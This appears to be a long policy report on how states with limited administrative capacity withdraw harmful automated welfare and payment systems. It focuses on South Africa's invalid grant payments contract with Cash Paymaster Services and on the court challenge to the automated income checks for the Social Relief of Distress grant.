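# Withdrawing Harmful AI Systems from Welfare, Identity and Payments in States with Limited Administrative Capacity

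## What it means to withdraw an automated system, and why weak administrations find it hard

Many governments use automated systems to decide who receives food, cash or health cover, to check people's identity, and to pay them. Some of these systems cut off people who qualify, and some run without a lawful basis. Rollback means ending or undoing the use of such a system, in whole or in part, once it is operating. This is harder than declining to buy the system, because people already depend on the money paid through it. It is harder still for a government with few staff, incomplete records and technology owned by a contractor.

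South Africa faced this problem in March 2017. A private company, Cash Paymaster Services, paid the country's old-age, disability, child support and other social grants. The Constitutional Court, the country's highest, had already declared the company's contract invalid because of flaws in the tender. The Constitutional Court of South Africa (2014) put the number of recipients at about 15 million. In mid-March, about two weeks before the contract was due to end on 31 March, the government told the Court that no one else could pay the grants for the foreseeable future. The judges found no sign of a contingency plan and ordered the company to go on paying for another year (*Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others*, 2017). If they had let the unlawful contract lapse, the grants might have stopped on 1 April.

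### The systems in question

States use three kinds of system for much of this work. A proxy means test estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roofing, schooling and assets, using weights that statisticians usually fit by regression on survey data. Record matching links entries in different databases that seem to concern the same person, so a car registration, for example, can count against a claim for food. Biometric authentication checks identity by comparing a fingerprint, face or iris with a stored record, often at the counter where people collect their money or rations.

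Whether these systems count as AI depends on the definition. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of software: software that applies a fixed legal formula, statistical scoring with a formula that a person can inspect, and machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data and stores them only as numerical weights. If AI means machine learning, a classical proxy means test is not AI. Record-matching software is AI under this definition if it has learned from examples how alike two names must be, but not if it only looks for the same identity number in two files. Face recognition now generally uses machine learning, while many fingerprint matchers compare ridge patterns using rules that engineers wrote. A broader definition that counts any software that infers a result from data would also include the proxy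 means test. *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (Amnesty International, 2024) uses the wider term "algorithmic systems", which covers all of these.

The label "AI" has legal force in some places. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes AI that authorities use to judge eligibility for public assistance as high-risk. The label probably matters less for withdrawal. A simple formula is as hard to contest as a learned one if the government keeps it secret, as Colombia did with parameters of its Sisbén poverty score. In South Africa, a payments contract was enough to make withdrawal difficult for the state.

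### Five responses to a faulty system

A government that finds a serious fault can do several things, and public argument tends to run them together:

- A pause is a temporary halt, after which the system may resume, changed or unchanged.
- Repair changes the data, the formula, the rules or the contract terms and keeps the system.
- Replacement moves the same task to another system or supplier, or back to staff.
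- Permanent withdrawal ends the use of the system for good.
- Redress restores entitlements, money or records to the people whom the system wronged.

Any of these can happen without the others. The South African order of 2017 was a repair without a pause, because the company kept paying on the old terms while the Court added a ban on inviting recipients to share their confidential information for marketing. A withdrawal can also cover a single function. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) collects 61 cases of paused or cancelled government systems, including one in which Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its MiDAS software for automated fraud assessments in 2015.

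Governments can leave out redress more easily than any other response. Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, ran for nearly four years before it stopped. Like the Michigan system, it made the people it accused prove their innocence, and Redden and colleagues link the two to wrongful debt collection, bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown. Switching off the software prevents new false debts but does not refund people who have already paid. Governments also sometimes provide redress without withdrawing the system. A household wins back its benefit on appeal and officials correct its file, but they keep applying the formula that produced the error to everyone else.

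### Capacity to do what?

Administrative capacity is a state's ability to carry out a given task with its own staff, records, money and technology. The definition specifies a task because a state that does one thing well may do another badly. In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) argue that any discussion of capability will disappoint until someone asks "capability to do what?", and they give an example from Kenya. A randomised trial in the west of the country found that children learned more when schools cut class sizes by hiring teachers on contracts that the school and community could decline to renew. When Kenya extended the policy nationwide, a non-governmental organisation ran it in some areas and the education ministry in others. Children made the same gains as before where the organisation ran it, but no gains where the ministry did.

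A state can have strong courts and weak benefit offices because the two do different kinds of work. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock distinguish work that a few experts can do at the centre, such as central banking, from work that needs many people to carry out many transactions. Constitutional judging is more like the first kind. Eleven judges decided the South African case, two days after the hearing. Paying 15 million people by hand each month would require 7,500 clerks who did nothing else, even if each clerk made 100 payments a day for 20 days a month. The state would also need a current list of whom to pay and how much, and a contractor may be the only party that holds one in usable form.

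India has the same gap between its courts and its front-line offices. It ranks above average on general measures of state capability, yet studies cited by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock found 40 to 70 percent of health workers absent in Rajasthan and Karnataka. Low revenue is part of the explanation. In 2006 India's government revenue was about $102 per person, roughly a fifth of what the United States collected per person in 1902, adjusted for inflation. India's economy has grown a good deal since then, so the figure reflects the conditions in which its administration developed rather than its present budget.

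A government's claim that it lacks capacity still deserves some scepticism, because sometimes the problem is that nobody started the work in time. In the 2017 case, the state-owned South African Post Office told the Court that it could take over the distribution of grants, immediately or in the medium term. The judges wrote that the offer gave them a real sense that the state could run the payments itself, given enough will and energy, though they did not treat it as a way out of the emergency.

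The standard terms for this kind of weakness come from the sociologist Michael Mann. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded, but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. A constitutional court's legal authority over the government is distinct from both kinds of power, and does not supply the staff or records needed to carry out its rulings.

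Mann traced infrastructural power to techniques such as written records, a central division of labour and fast communication, and stressed that none of them belongs to the state alone. A government can therefore rely on others to carry out its decisions. In his account, the medieval European state governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns provided and controlled. The same description fits a grants agency with a single payments contractor. The state looks capable while the money arrives, but its dependence becomes clear when it tries to part with the contractor.

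Automation is often a response to this shortage of staff, but an argument by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock raises a problem for that approach. They use the phrase "premature load bearing" for asking an organisation to do a task before it is able to. They think the result is often worse than slow progress, because the strain can destroy what little capacity existed. In customs data from Kenya and Pakistan, for example, the rate that officers actually collected rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached around 60 percent. Beyond that point, higher tariffs did not raise the collected rate, so the gap between the two widened.

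Their examples concern tax, permits and clinics, so extending the argument to benefit software is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Installing new technology does not create an organisation that can act on its output. In one Indian trial, clinics installed fingerprint machines to record attendance, but managers never used the data to discipline anyone, and doctors' attendance did not change. Where a system has taken over the work of a missing workforce, all that work returns to the administration on the day the system stops. Rollback can then itself be a premature load, unless there is a fallback channel, meaning another working way to enrol, verify or pay people when the automated system is off or wrong.

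### Why stopping gets harder with time

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a general version of this difficulty, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

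The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that people have sometimes controlled a technology in time. Civil aviation became very safe, and regulators cut air pollution from engines that were already on the road. On this account, control tends to succeed where people already understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new.

Governments can arguably foresee the harm that automated benefit systems cause. The typical harm is an exclusion error, which means wrongly treating an eligible person or household as ineligible, and researchers have measured such errors for years. Frota cites a 2020 study by Kidd and Athias as finding that proxy means tests can miss more than 70 percent of the people they should reach. A government that buys such a test now cannot easily claim that it was unaware of the risk. The remaining problem is that these systems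 become harder to control over time.

The cases in Redden and colleagues fit this reading only loosely. Of their 61 systems, 18 were stopped by pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, and 12 ended during development or after a pilot. The other 31 were withdrawn after authorities had put them to use, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18 of those withdrawals. However, all 61 cases come from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, where auditors, reporters and litigants have resources. A list of cancelled systems also cannot show how many harmful ones were never stopped.

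Lock-in makes an automated system harder to withdraw, and it has several sources. The first is the loss of staff who can do the work without the software. When software takes over assessment, a ministry moves or loses the people who used to do it, and those who remain get out of practice. Serbia's Social Card registry, a database for welfare claims that began operating in 2022, shows an early stage of this. Frota reports that the registry's design limited social workers' discretion to check a family's circumstances through field visits.

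The law can also prevent a return to the old system. A new scheme may come with a statute that repeals the old one, and if a court strikes down the new scheme, officials may have no legal power to reopen the former register or payment method. Where databases are linked, shutting down one system can cause faults in others. Korea, a high-capacity state, has links of this kind: its health insurer computes people's contributions from more than 30 connected databases.

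Contracts produce vendor lock-in, a dependence on the supplier that makes changing or leaving a system costly or impossible. The supplier may own the software, the payment terminals and the knowledge of how they fit together. Procurement law slows withdrawal further. South Africa's constitution, for example, requires competitive contracting, so the state must hold a new tender to replace an unlawfully appointed supplier.

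Millions of people may already hold the system's card or have given their fingerprints. Moving them to another system can mean registering them again, which risks losing those who cannot travel or lack papers. South African judges recognised this danger in 2014 when they ordered a new tender, and they required safeguards so that no one would lose a lawful grant through any re-registration and payments would continue without a break. Suppliers, and officials who staked their reputations on the project, also gain reasons to keep it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this growth of interests as central to Collingridge's argument.

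### What a court can order

When judges find a system unlawful, stopping it causes the same disruption, and the remedy they choose determines what happens to claimants in the meantime. A court can issue a temporary order, called an interim order, before its final decision, for instance to halt enrolment until it has heard the case. Such an order is most useful while few people depend on the system.

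A declaration of invalidity is a ruling that a law, contract or official decision has no legal force. It may remove the legal basis for an automated system at once, but two devices can postpone this effect. A stay stops a judgment from taking effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that has lost in court may keep the system running until the appeal ends. A suspended declaration of invalidity is part of the judgment itself. The court rules that something is unlawful but lets it continue for a set time while the authorities fix the fault.

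Section 172(1)(b) of South Africa's constitution, which Justice Froneman quoted in *AllPay Consolidated Investment Holdings* (2014), expressly allows a court to make any order that is "just and equitable", including one that suspends a declaration of invalidity for any period and on any conditions. In that judgment the Constitutional Court declared the grants contract invalid and suspended the declaration while the state ran the tender again. Suspension protects people who depend on a payment, but it also relieves the pressure on the government to build an alternative, because the unlawful arrangement keeps working.

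A supervised order, which South African lawyers call a structural interdict, is meant to restore that pressure by requiring the government to report its progress to the court. In 2014 the Constitutional Court ordered the grants agency to report at each stage of the new tender. But judges depend on what officials tell them. The Court ended its supervision in November 2015, after the agency decided against a new contractor and assured the judges that it would be ready to pay the grants itself. Within five months, the manager in charge of the project knew that the agency would not be ready.

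## South Africa's grant payments contract: ruled invalid in 2013, kept running until 2018

On 3 February 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) signed a five-year contract with Cash Paymaster Services to pay social grants nationwide. The company enrolled recipients, recorded their biometric data, issued their cards, checked their identity and paid them, electronically or in cash at pay points. By early 2014 it had re-enrolled nearly 21 million people, or 99.76 percent of beneficiaries by SASSA's count. That total is higher than the usual figure of about 15 million recipients, probably because it includes children whose carers collect for them.

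The technology was simple. The biometric checks confirmed people's identity and did not estimate their income or need. SASSA still administered the grants and drew up the monthly payment file, but it could not deliver the money itself. In *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), the Constitutional Court called the contractor the "gatekeeper" of the right to social security and, for practical purposes, the operational arm of the national administration in paying grants.

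SASSA thought the arrangement worked well. It told the Court that the fee had fallen from R32 to R16.44 per person, which would save R800 million a year, and that re-registration had left the social development department with R2 billion in unspent funds. The R2 billion figure does not separate fraudulent claims from eligible people who failed to re-register.

### The tender rulings of 2013 and 2014

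A losing bidder, AllPay, challenged the award. The Constitutional Court declared it invalid on 29 November 2013, according to LawLibrary, although some of the Court's later judgments date the ruling to September. SASSA had not verified the winning company's claims about black economic empowerment, which count in South African public tenders. It had also sent bidders a notice that did not make clear what biometric verification they had to offer. Only one bidder remained at the second stage, so SASSA could not compare prices.

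The judges then had to decide what to do about a contract that millions of people relied on. AllPay estimated that a new tender and handover would take nine and a half months at most. Cash Paymaster Services expected the tender alone to take at least 12 months, and SASSA expected the whole change to take 24 months or more. SASSA and Cash Paymaster Services also argued that nobody else could realistically take over. The judges rejected that argument because the flawed tender had prevented a proper comparison with competitors.

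On 17 April 2014 the Court declared the contract invalid, suspended the declaration and ordered a new tender. It required the new contract to last five years, since no rival would make the large upfront investment for the short time left on the old one. But SASSA did not have to award the tender. If it chose not to, the old contract would run until its original end date, 31 March 2017, and the agency would then pay the grants itself. SASSA had already told the judges that it planned to take over by April 2017.

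### A promise that SASSA could not keep

SASSA ran the tender but decided in October 2015 not to award the contract. The Court ended its supervision on 25 November because of an assurance SASSA had given on 5 November. But by 19 April 2016 at the latest, the project manager, Zodwa Mvulane, knew that SASSA would miss the deadline.

In May 2016, Cash Paymaster Services suggested that SASSA might do better to extend the contract. Senior lawyers advised SASSA three times between June and November to tell the Court about the problem. The minister of social development, Bathabile Dlamini, said she learned of it only in October. Three people led SASSA that year, one as acting chief executive. SASSA finally applied to the Court on 28 February 2017, then tried to withdraw the application the next day on the minister's instruction.

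SASSA and the minister argued that they had no duty to report once supervision had ended. The Constitutional Court of South Africa called this "disingenuous and incorrect" in March 2017. The 2014 order still gave SASSA only two lawful options, running a competitive tender or paying the grants itself, and SASSA knew it could manage neither in time.

### Why a private company had to keep paying

Cash Paymaster Services accepted that it still had a duty to recipients, but argued that only a negotiated contract could settle what the duty required. With two weeks left, negotiating would have given the company strong leverage over the price.

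The Court relied on its 2014 reasoning. Under South Africa's constitution, any institution that performs a public function under legislation is an "organ of state". Paying social grants is such a function, so the company was an organ of state for the purposes of this contract, even though the government did not control it. Recipients had also come to depend on the company over several years. In the judges' view, a firm in that position had to keep paying the grants, but only until a workable replacement was running. This duty came from the constitution and outlasted the contract, so the Court could set the terms if the parties had not.

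The judges extended the contract on its old terms for 12 months from 1 April 2017. They reasoned that no party should profit from a threat to people's rights, and that the company should not normally lose money by protecting those rights. The company could ask the National Treasury to review the price. Justice Froneman admitted that the order pushed the limits of the Court's power. Justice Madlanga agreed with the outcome but saw no need to extend an invalid contract, and would have ordered the company to keep paying the grants.

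The order also allowed the company to use recipients' personal information only to pay grants, or for other purposes that the minister approved under the Social Assistance Act. The ban on inviting recipients to "opt in" to marketing covered this contract and any later payment method that SASSA chose. The *4th Report to Minister of Social Development* (2018), by the Technical Committee for Payments of Grants and SASSA Governance, linked the contract with unauthorised deductions for electricity and airtime and with life cover policies that most recipients disputed. The Black Sash Trust, the human rights group that brought the case, had also asked that the company hand over recipients' data at the end of the contract and keep copies only for people who remained its customers, but the order did not include this.

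The Court also tightened its supervision. Every three months the minister and SASSA had to file sworn reports listing each step and its date, and report any material change at once. The Auditor-General and independent experts would check these reports, so the judges no longer had to rely on the agency's word. ITWeb (2017) reported in June that the Court had appointed ten experts, including Gill Marcus, a former governor of the central bank.

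### The second missed deadline

The panel gave early warning in a scathing first report, published in September 2017 according to the timeline in GroundUp's *SASSA's failures make smooth grant handover impossible, warn experts* (2017). In November it recommended that the company continue with cash payments after the new deadline. The Mail & Guardian reported that by then the experts thought repeated failures to decide and act had made a smooth transition "virtually impossible". The panel also complained that SASSA was withholding information, and the Chief Justice responded on 7 November by demanding monthly reports and a written contingency plan.

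SASSA had meanwhile turned to the South African Post Office, but found in September that the Post Office lacked the capacity to pay grants in cash. SASSA decided to hold a tender for cash payments but did not advertise it until 24 January 2018. It blamed part of the delay on a Treasury rule against advertising tenders over the holidays. On 6 February it asked the Court for another six months.

At the hearing on 6 March 2018, SASSA's lawyer told the Constitutional Court that the contingency plan the judges had ordered did not exist. SASSA filed one three days later. In *South Africa Social Security Agency and another v Minister of Social Development* (2018), the Court found it hard to avoid the inference that SASSA had wanted to force it to extend the contract. The judges considered that SASSA's poor explanation, its uncertain prospects of meeting a new deadline and the need to end the litigation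 all favoured refusal, but about 2.8 million poor people would then have missed their grants through no fault of their own. On 23 March the Court extended the contract to the end of September, for cash payments only.

### Six months of transfer

By then, Susan Shabangu had replaced Dlamini as minister, and the Post Office took over under an agreement between state bodies. Shabangu set up a Technical Committee in May 2018 to oversee the change. According to the committee, Cash Paymaster Services had about 3,161,000 cash recipients in April, 221,599 in September and none in the payment file for October. The number fell by an average of almost 590,000 a month between April and September.

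A second, larger group, the roughly 8.5 million people using the old SASSA card in April, had to exchange it for a new one. By 24 September about 6.65 million had done so, and fewer than a million people who received their grants electronically still had to. In September the agency paid grants for about 5.4 million beneficiaries into accounts at Postbank, the Post Office's banking arm, and for 10.7 million into commercial bank accounts.

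The changeover was fast partly because the state did not rebuild the company's cash network at its old size. OFM's *Sassa's cash payments plan not yet clear* described a plan to cut the number of cash recipients to about 800,000 by moving most of them to the Post Office. People with a card could draw their money at branches, shops and cash machines. By mid-September 2018 the Post Office had served 1,030 of the 1,265 remaining pay points and paid 410,545 people there.

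The change was hardest on people who still depended on pay points. SASSA and the Post Office had not signed a service agreement, and the Technical Committee found that SASSA had been late in telling the Post Office which pay points to serve. Officials moved pay dates without properly telling recipients, and some people made two or three trips before they got their money. At Salt Lake, a mining settlement in the Northern Cape, a return trip to the nearest town cost R140, and about 220 recipients preferred to collect on site. Cash payments started at least five days after the money had reached people's accounts. The Post Office had piloted its own biometric system in August, but it was not fully working, so staff paid by hand and coordinated by telephone and WhatsApp.

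The committee conceded that three months had been too little time for the Post Office to plan cash payments. The court-appointed panel found that in October, after the handover, logistical and operational faults still undermined payments at branches and pay points (News24, *Sassa makes concerted effort to transfer beneficiaries but still faces challenges*, 2018).

The outgoing contractor, Cash Paymaster Services, also had reasons to hold on to its customers. About two million grant recipients had accounts with its sister company, EasyPay Everywhere, according to GroundUp's *CPS accused of blocking transfer of social grants*. SASSA told the panel that Cash Paymaster Services opened some pay points a day early and served only people with EasyPay cards, which put pressure on others to apply for one. The panel also heard that the company's agents were interfering with card swaps. In September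 2018 about 3.3 million beneficiaries still received their grants through Grindrod Bank, which worked with the company, so many recipients remained customers of the same commercial network even though the state had withdrawn the contract.

Postbank still pays grants, and in 2026 it made recipients change cards again. It told holders of the gold SASSA card to collect a black Postbank card by 31 August, when the old one would stop working. SAnews' *Social Grant beneficiaries urged to switch to Black Cards before deadline* (2026) reported that the exchange was free and that Postbank had ruled out an extension. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that in July the newly appointed minister, Dina Pule, promised that payments would continue without interruption. By the deadline, 70,000 people had not collected the new card, according to Bizcommunity's *Don't be in Sassa's black books*. Under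 Postbank's rules, they could not access their money until they did.

That group is small compared with the millions who had to move in 2018, but a missed payment is just as serious for each person in it. SASSA promised in 2015 to become the paymaster but never did. It relies on Postbank and commercial banks, some of which now also check incomes for a separate relief grant, as May (2026) describes in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system*.

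### The dispute over profits

In 2014 the Court said that Cash Paymaster Services had no right to benefit from an unlawful contract, and ordered audited accounts. Working out the profit took eight years after the contract ended. SASSA's accountants, RAiN, suspected that the company's auditors had understated the profit by about R800 million, partly because money might have moved to the parent company, now called Lesaka. In 2021 Freedom Under Law, a legal advocacy group, won an order setting a timetable for handing over documents and verifying the accounts. In 2022 the Treasury still could not approve a final figure. By then Cash Paymaster Services was in liquidation, which SASSA had applied for.

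In *Black Sash Trust and Another v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2026), the Constitutional Court decided the matter without a full investigation because it thought one would be pointless against an insolvent company. Instead, it adjusted the auditors' figures. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) lists the changes, which give the following calculation.

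| Item | R million (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Profit over the original five years | 705.3 |
| Profit during the 12-month extension | 104.3 |
| Loss during the six-month extension | −557.0 |
| Redundancy costs that the company never incurred | +107.0 |
| Empowerment spending without support or wrongly charged to the company | +325.4 |
| Separate High Court repayment order, with interest | −529.0 |
| SASSA's claim for services that the company did not provide | −74.8 |
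| Amount to refund | 81.3 |

The judges avoided a general rule that contractors must give up all profit from an invalid public contract, so an innocent firm may sometimes keep its profit. They treated this company differently because it had acted as an organ of state, and because the Court had kept the contract in force to protect grant recipients, not the company's commercial rights. Freedom Under Law (2026) welcomed the ruling.

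SASSA may never recover the refund. The liquidator found about R51 million in undisputed assets, against proved claims of R778.5 million. The tax authority has claimed a further R401 million and would rank ahead of SASSA if that claim succeeds. The refund is owed to SASSA, so it would not compensate people who lost part of their grants to disputed deductions.

### Was SASSA unable to take over, or did its leaders not try?

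SASSA did lack capacity. The Technical Committee thought it lacked the resources to develop a suitable payment system, or even to assess what others were offering. In March 2017 the Court could not test the Post Office's offer, so it had to treat Cash Paymaster Services as the only option. Six months later SASSA found that the Post Office could not handle cash.

Some evidence suggests that the state did have a way out of the contract. Several companies responded to the cash tender of January 2018, and the judges inferred from this that the necessary equipment was available. They also noted that SASSA never explained why the government had not equipped the Post Office. The quick transfer later that year also suggests that a way out existed, but it is weaker evidence about SASSA's own capacity, because the Post Office and the banks did most of the work and far fewer people ended up collecting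 cash at pay points.

Leaders did take some steps to prepare for the takeover. In July 2015 Dlamini ordered the appointment of "work streams", teams led by people she had chosen. They reported to her rather than to the head of SASSA, and filed no written reports. The Mail & Guardian put their cost at more than R40 million. In June 2017 the Constitutional Court of South Africa recorded an allegation by the agency's chief executive and a former head of the department that the minister's parallel structure had produced a deliberate "self-created emergency" meant to benefit the company.

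The Court asked a retired judge, Bernard Ngoepe, to establish the facts. He confirmed that the work streams had reported directly to the minister, and found that she had kept this from the Court because she feared personal liability for legal costs. He also found that Mvulane had reported to the minister regularly. This is hard to reconcile with the minister's account that she learned of the problem only in October 2016, six months after Mvulane knew.

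In September 2018 the Constitutional Court held that Dlamini's conduct was at best reckless and grossly negligent. It ordered her to pay 20 percent of the applicants' costs herself and asked prosecutors to consider a perjury charge. The judges did not find that she had created the emergency to help the company. Their order punished her for misleading the Court, so it is not evidence that SASSA would have met the deadline under a better minister.

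The best-supported explanation for the first failure is that SASSA could not do the work and its leaders wasted the time they had to arrange something else. Mvulane knew in April 2016, eleven months before the deadline, that the plan would fail. SASSA could have used those months to return to the Court, run a tender or test what the Post Office could do.

The second failure looks more like slow administration. In its August 2018 judgment the Court criticised Dlamini for leaving oversight to a committee of ministers, and SASSA for its unexplained delays. It found no bad faith or gross negligence by Dlamini or by the acting chief executive, Pearl Bhengu. Bhengu had sought Treasury approval to use the Post Office soon after her appointment in July 2017.

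## South Africa's automated income checks for the relief grant

South Africa's newer Social Relief of Distress grant gives R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves, and about 8 million people receive it. Its automated income checks are hard to remove because they keep people off the grant, and without them the state would probably have to pay millions more people. This obstacle differs from the one with Cash Paymaster Services, which was hard to remove because the state had no other working way to pay people. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down the regulations that authorise the checks (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*; Twala, 2025). The government appealed, and the checks still run every month.

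The government created the grant in May 2020 to pay R350 a month to people without work during the pandemic. In April 2022 the social development minister moved it from disaster law to the Social Assistance Act, which governs the country's other grants, and tightened the rules. People could now apply only online, the income limit fell from R595 to R350 a month, and bank data overrode other records. Between March and April 2022 applications dropped from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower income limit probably explains some of that drop, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the automated checks. The Black Sash sued, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624, where it has stayed since August 2022.

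### From the online form to the appeal

An applicant starts with an online form that asks for a name, address, identity number, phone number and bank details. It also asks how much money the applicant received last month, including gifts and donations. Some people never complete the form because they have no smartphone, no signal or no experience with online forms. The government told the High Court that these people could borrow a phone from a relative or, in rural areas, from their chief.

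SASSA then uses record matching to look for the applicant in several state databases: its own grants register, the government payroll, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and tax records. A match can lead to refusal even if the record is out of date. Someone who lost a job months ago may still appear as employed. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, said that tax records could lag by 18 months and that employers did not always update the unemployment fund. May reports in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that he admitted "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

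SASSA began using bank data to make up for these bad records, first to reconsider refusals on appeal and then as part of the main test. Each month SASSA sends the banks a file of applicants and recipients. The banks add up the money that entered each account in the previous month and report whether the total exceeded R624.

The software looks people up in databases and adds up their bank deposits, neither of which needs machine learning. The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", although the software does not estimate income from details such as a family's roof or schooling.

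The bank check can add up an applicant's deposits correctly and still misjudge their means. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA told her that the check had found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. The check also counts loans and money held for a relative as income. If one applicant passes money to another in the same household, the check can count it twice. It also treats one good month as proof of sufficient means, although the applicant may earn nothing the next month.

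People who are refused can appeal online within 90 days to an independent tribunal. But the regulations bar evidence they did not supply with the application, and the form has no place to upload extra documents. Someone in Sibya's position therefore could not use a funeral invoice to explain the deposit. The government's lawyer later described another way to correct errors, in which applicants learn why they were refused and get the faulty database updated. That may help with an old employment record, but it cannot help when the bank has recorded a deposit correctly and SASSA has wrongly treated it as income.

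Approval does not guarantee payment either. Both sides accepted in the High Court that 10 to 15 percent of successful applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical faults and people who had not supplied correct bank or phone details.

### Who can change the bank check

SASSA has contracts for these checks with six banks: Absa, African Bank, FNB, Nedbank, Standard Bank and Tyme Bank. Daily Maverick's *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* (2026) quotes a clause from the contracts under which SASSA combines the banks' answers with other information and decides eligibility in its "sole discretion". The regulations state only that SASSA "may" use the checks. Neither the clause nor the regulations require SASSA to refuse someone because of a bank's answer. SASSA therefore has more legal freedom than it had with Cash Paymaster Services, which controlled the payments.

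Improving the check would require more cooperation from the banks. They hold the details of each deposit, while SASSA, according to van Vrede, is told only that the total passed the limit. When people complained in the early days, SASSA's technical staff sent the record to the bank's technical staff, who looked for a programming mistake. Van Vrede thought errors were unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. But complaints are usually about what a deposit was for. To resolve them, either the banks would have to classify deposits or SASSA would have to see people's transactions, which would reduce their privacy.

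SASSA also cannot switch to another supplier, because only a person's own bank has their records. In allAfrica's *Most Social Grant Fraud Involves Officials, Not Beneficiaries, Report Says*, May warns that outsourcing has moved much of the knowledge needed to deal with recipients out of government.

SASSA cannot change other parts of the test. The minister of social development sets the income limit by regulation, and the finance minister must agree. The Treasury told the High Court that this requirement amounts to a veto over grant regulations. Twala read the power more narrowly, holding that the finance minister has a say over the money but cannot dictate rules to keep the number of recipients down.

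### What the High Court struck down

The Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around social security, began the case in July 2023. They supported it with sworn statements from 79 grant applicants. On 23 January 2025, Twala ruled for them on nearly every point.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| People may apply only online | SASSA must also accept applications at its offices |
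| No definition of "income" or "financial support" | Income means regular money from work, business or investments. Financial support means other regular money to which the person has a legal right |
| Checks against state databases | Invalid |
| Checks with banks | Invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | Applicants may submit new evidence |
| Payments stop when the year's budget runs out | Invalid |
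| Income limit of R624 and grant of R370 | Invalid; the minister must deliver a plan to raise both within four months |

He also gave SASSA four months to produce a plan for paying approved applicants on time. The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems.

The parties agreed that the state databases were unreliable, and Twala found it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep them up to date. He called the bank check irrational because it does not distinguish deposits by their purpose. He accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and error. He let the questions about gifts and donations stand, provided SASSA does not count such money as income.

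Twala also found that the government had an ulterior purpose for the checks, which was to save money by cutting the number of recipients. He inferred this partly from the government's continued use of checks it knew to be faulty, and partly from its argument that a narrower definition of income would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant. The evidence for this purpose is weaker than the evidence that the checks made errors. The Treasury denied it and said the checks were meant to exclude people who did not qualify. Van Vrede's account also gives a more innocent reason for the bank check, which is that it was introduced to make up for bad state data.

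The applicants had proposed a milder remedy as an alternative, under which SASSA would have ignored the bank results until it fixed specific faults and reported to the court within six months. Twala instead removed the legal basis for both checks, and unlike the Constitutional Court in 2014, he did not suspend the declaration of invalidity. SASSA could still have relied on grant applicants' own declarations and a screening questionnaire, which the regulations also allow. The Treasury argued that, without the bank check, the state would pay people who did not need the money. The order included no back pay for people wrongly refused because of the checks, and the applicants in the case had not asked for any.

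### The checks spread during the appeal

None of this took effect, because the government sought to appeal on 13 February 2025, which suspended the ruling. The applicants wanted the appeal limited to some of the orders, but in March Twala allowed it against the whole judgment because he thought splitting the case would delay the outcome.

The appeal therefore suspended all of the High Court's orders, including the one that would have widened the grant's appeal process. The government had largely conceded that point. Its lawyers had accepted in the High Court that the process was too narrow and should allow further evidence.

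Meanwhile, SASSA came to rely more on the banks. The six contracts started on 1 March 2025, five weeks after the judge declared the bank check invalid, and run until 31 July 2027. They also cover six-monthly checks on other grants, including those for old age, disability and child support. A loss on appeal would now disrupt more of SASSA's work than it would have in early 2025.

### The figures at the August 2026 hearing

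The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, argued that only an automated process could handle the roughly 15 million people on the grant's system, and that human assessment would lead to "administrative paralysis" (Damons 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). He also told the judges that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method, because the programme would have to be redesigned.

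The claim is plausible if officials had to assess everyone by hand every month, but it is less convincing as an objection to smaller repairs. If officials spent ten minutes on each of the roughly one million appeals a month, they would need about 1,040 full-time staff. That is a large team, but a small fraction of what a monthly review of 15 million people would require.

Judge Pieter Meyer asked the government why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone. The government pointed to self-service kiosks, but the applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, replied that SASSA had only piloted them at some offices.

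Brickhill also told the court that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants, a figure he attributed to "some of the sources" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The High Court record contains a similar estimate from a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a Treasury team. The researchers reasoned that the unemployment data was one to two years old and that South Africans often move in and out of work. From this they estimated that 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent, were wrongly rejected.

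The 35 percent is a share of eligible people, not of all applicants, and it did not come from an audit of individual refusals. It also predates the 2022 rules that gave bank data priority. It is good evidence that the databases caused errors on a huge scale, but it does not show the current error rate.

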